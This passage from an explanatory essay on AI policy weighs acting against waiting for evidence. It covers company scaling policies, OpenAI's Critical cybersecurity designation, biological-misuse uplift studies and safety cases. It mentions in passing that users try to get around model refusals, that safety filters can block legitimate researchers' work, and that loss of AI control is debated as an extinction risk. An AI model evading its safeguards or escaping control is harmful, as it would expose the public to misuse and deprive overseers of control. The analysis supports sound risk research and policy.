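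If the delay made the rule useless, *r* would be zero and the test would waste money, because the government could do nothing with the answer. The threshold for acting now would then fall from 18% to 10%. Bengio's phrase about mitigation becoming impossible matters because a risk that nobody can control later justifies action at a lower probability than one that a government can still reduce next year.

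A poor test also strengthens the case for acting. If the test missed three in ten real threats, the threshold would be about 14%. Real AI tests do miss things, because what they measure differs from how systems behave in use.

The weak point of the calculation is *p*, which nobody knows for a new risk. The calculation can still narrow a disagreement. Experts who put the probability at 5% and 40% would both reject doing nothing, so they would only have to argue about whether to test first. The averages also don't show how the burden is divided, with banks bearing most of the cost of the rule and customers most of the harm from fraud. A government may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster it couldn't recover from, just as people pay more for home insurance than they lose on average.

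### Warning signs agreed in advance

Bengio describes two kinds of arrangement that "may reduce this dilemma". Under one, new evidence of a risk triggers specific measures. Under the other, a developer has to provide evidence of safety before releasing a new model.

Arrangements with a trigger are often **if-then commitments**, in which a developer decides in advance which test result would worry it and how it would respond. For example, it might promise that if a model can find serious flaws in banking software without help, only approved security researchers will be able to use that ability.

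In the bank example, preparation would mean writing the call-back rule before the test starts, so that the rule can take effect as soon as the result is known. If the rule then still prevented 45% of the harm, instead of 30%, testing first would be the better choice up to a probability of 45%. Preparation makes it less dangerous for governments to wait while they look for better evidence.

Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 that describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. The documents differ in which risks they cover, where they set thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, names if-then commitments in his foreword to the February 2026 edition as one of three practical approaches to reducing serious failures, alongside model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

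#### Anthropic withdraws a promise to pause

Three weeks after that edition came out, Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to its models' capabilities, took effect. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026), the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

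One reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone bears the whole cost, while its competitors may soon release something equally dangerous. Suppose a pause would cost each of five companies $20 million, and would prevent half of a $400 million harm if all five paused but only 5% if one paused alone. A joint pause would cost $100 million and prevent $200 million of harm, so it would be worth the cost if the harm were at least 50% likely. A company pausing alone would spend $20 million to prevent $20 million of harm, so it would break even only if the harm were certain.

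By the same argument, such a promise does little to protect the public. Anthropic is most likely to lack a lead when competition is fierce, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The International AI Safety Report 2026 had warned that firms that spend heavily on reducing risks may fall behind, and that there was limited evidence of how well voluntary measures work over time. A trigger can shorten the delay between evidence and action only if the company still feels bound by it when the evidence arrives.

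The revised policy relies more on Anthropic's Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. These could give outsiders more evidence about its models, depending on how detailed they are, but describing a risk doesn't commit anyone to act on it.

#### OpenAI designates a model Critical

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is more encouraging. The company sorts its models by how much they could contribute to severe harm in areas such as hacking. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a more serious level. According to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, it also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls.

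In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI confirmed Astra as its first model at the Critical level. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities. OpenAI responded to the warning sign by tightening its controls before the public release, while it was still unsure.

The release still began two days after the designation. That may have been a sound decision, because the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, but its safety depends on how well those refusals work against people who try to get around them. OpenAI both set the threshold and decided that the safeguards were good enough. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to check a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before a release.

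Governments find it hard to do this work through legislation alone. Major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement, while OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in less than seven months.

### A duty to show evidence of safety

With a trigger, a developer can normally release a model unless a test reveals a danger. If the developer instead has a duty to show evidence of safety, it has to hold the model back until it has made a convincing case. The same evidence can therefore lead to opposite decisions. If tests leave a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a developer that waits for proof of danger will release it, but a regulator that accepts at most a 5% chance will block the release.

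The usual format is a **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For a hospital chatbot, a safety case might combine test results, limits on what the chatbot may discuss and a plan for doctors to review its advice. Some AI companies refer to safety cases in their risk frameworks. OpenAI's statement in August followed similar reasoning, as the company tightened controls when it could not rule out a danger.

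It is hard to decide how much evidence is enough. Bengio wrote in January 2025 that computer scientists could not guarantee that "System X will not do Y". Requiring proof that a model is safe would therefore amount to a ban, while requiring only some evidence might be a formality.

Testing alone can't solve this for rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a model gives a harmful answer less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million representative tests with no harmful answers. Developers therefore have to rely partly on arguments about how a system works, but they understand little about how their own models work internally.

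Someone also has to check the case. The January 2025 edition notes that independent and regulatory audits need more money, expertise and access to systems than was available. Without such audits, the duty would mainly reward companies for writing persuasive documents.

A duty that applies only at release also fails to cover models while companies are using them internally. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies use internal systems that are more capable than those the public can buy. A model can cause harm inside a company, or through the company's use of it, long before anyone has to submit a safety case.

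### Biological misuse as a test case

The possibility that AI could help someone make a biological weapon illustrates the dilemma. The potential harm is enormous, experiments are difficult, and much of the knowledge is also useful for medicine.

In May 2024 the interim report found "no strong evidence" that current systems posed this risk, mainly because so few people had studied it. Bengio also recorded two problems with the studies that became important later. Researchers weren't sure that statistical significance was a good measure of a model's risk, and they found it hard to say how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

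#### Precautions without proof

In 2025 three leading companies took extra precautions without clear evidence that their models had crossed a dangerous threshold:

| Company | Model | Basis for the extra precautions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent | Treated as "High capability" although definitive evidence was lacking |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Further testing might have shown that the model had reached the threshold |
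| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | The model set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk |

The precautions included filters on what users could ask and what the models could answer.

The evidence at the time was mixed. In one study, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. But experts pointed out that a would-be attacker needs equipment, controlled materials and practical skill, which a chatbot can't supply.

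The most direct evidence comes from **uplift studies**, which compare people who have access to AI with people who have only the internet. Early uplift studies found small effects or none, and most of their results were not statistically significant. A later company study found that AI without safeguards gave substantial help. Bengio and colleagues caution that the early studies were small, may have used unrepresentative participants and went out of date quickly. Researchers also have to use harmless substitute tasks, partly because a realistic study could break national security laws or international treaties. A better test for biological weapons is therefore expensive and slow, and it may never be realistic enough to settle the question.

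The precautions also had drawbacks. A filter that blocks dangerous requests may also block a vaccine researcher's legitimate ones, and a company can't easily tell the two apart. The filters covered only part of the problem. A survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. In terms of the earlier formula, *H* was very large, *p* was unknown, and *s* was probably well below 100%.

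#### What the randomised trial changes

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. "LLM" stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots. The trial found no significant difference on its main outcome between novices who had AI and those who didn't.

This result gives considerable support to people who thought the precautions premature. Random assignment makes the comparison much stronger evidence than a benchmark because, apart from access to AI, the groups should differ only by chance. The result also supports the view that practical obstacles matter more than information, since a model can answer questions better than most specialists and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory.

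Those who supported the precautions can reply that a trial may find "no significant difference" even when AI has a real effect. Consider an invented trial with 100 novices in each group, in which 10% succeed without AI and 15% succeed with it. The success rate is half again as high with AI, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points lower to 14 points higher, so the result isn't significant. To detect a difference of that size reliably, researchers would need nearly 700 people in each group. For policy, the important result is the largest effect that a trial can rule out. The interim report raised this concern about statistical significance.

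They can also point out that the trial tested models from mid-2025. No comparable laboratory result for 2026 models seems to have come out by early October 2026. The trial also studied novices, so it doesn't show what AI can do for people who already have some training. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate about whether novices or people with training would benefit more.

The trial is good reason to doubt that chatbots of mid-2025 turned beginners into capable laboratory workers. It doesn't show that the companies were wrong to be careful, because they had to decide before they knew the result, and they claimed only that they could not exclude meaningful help. If they had waited for the trial, they would have had to delay their models for months or release them without the extra safeguards.

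Precautions taken because of uncertainty should change as the uncertainty falls. A company could state what test result would persuade it to loosen a filter, including which people and which model the test would need to involve. If no result would persuade it, the filter is permanent, and the company should defend it as a permanent restriction.

### Objections to the dilemma

One objection is that talk of waiting for evidence makes delay sound more neutral than it is. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, argues that demands for more evidence can hold up regulation. Bengio and colleagues cite it when discussing the dilemma, and Casper was in the writing group for all three full-length editions, so this criticism comes partly from one of the report's own writers.

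The objection is strongest where a company controls the evidence. A developer that keeps its test results and training data private can truthfully tell a regulator that the public evidence is weak, and then benefit from a gap it helped create. Anyone who demands proof before acting also assumes that having no rule does no harm, although the bank example shows that doing nothing can be the most harmful choice.

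The counterargument is that a low standard of evidence also produces bad rules. Some governments use training compute to decide which models need stricter oversight, which seemed sensible when larger training runs were the main source of progress. But these thresholds may miss gains from inference-time compute. A rule based on early evidence can therefore become ineffective within a few years, and it may be hard to replace once companies and officials have built their procedures around it. Governments could guard against both dangers by stating in advance what evidence would lead to a rule and giving the rule an end date.

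#### Rules that produce evidence

Some policies are designed to produce evidence, so the choice is not simply between acting and waiting. China, the European Union and the United States have called for or begun to introduce such measures. They include safety tests, published safety procedures, incident reports and protection for employees who reveal problems. These measures usually cost far less than restricting a technology, and they can show whether a restriction is necessary.

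In the bank example, the $2 million test serves this purpose, and it is the best choice over a wide range of probabilities. Reporting rules would also reduce the advantage companies get from keeping evidence private.

However, this approach works better for common harms than for rare ones. If AI voice fraud happens every day, banks will have useful figures within weeks. Incident reports provide very little information about a catastrophe that has never happened, and a government that relied on them would learn about the risk from the first disaster. Bengio and colleagues add that the new transparency and reporting rules are too recent for anyone to know how useful they will be.

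#### Measures that help whichever forecast is right

Governments can also avoid much of the dilemma by choosing measures that are useful even if the feared AI risk never appears. The 2026 edition covers such measures in a section on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. For example, better monitoring of infectious diseases and cleaner indoor air would limit an outbreak whether it began with an AI-assisted attack, a laboratory accident or an ordinary virus.

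The arithmetic is simple. Let *B* be the benefit that a measure brings in any case. Acting now is then better than doing nothing when

*p* > (*C* − *B*)/(*sH*)

If the call-back rule also prevented $15 million of ordinary telephone fraud, the threshold would fall from 10% to 2.5%. If it prevented $20 million or more, the rule would be worth having even if criminals never used AI, so officials could introduce it without first settling the argument about AI's future.

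Resilience takes time to build, though, and its costs are often immediate while its benefits are spread over many years. It also can't replace prevention where recovery may be impossible. A country can repay the victims of bank fraud or treat the victims of an outbreak, but it couldn't recover from human extinction, which some experts consider a plausible result of losing control of AI and others consider implausible.
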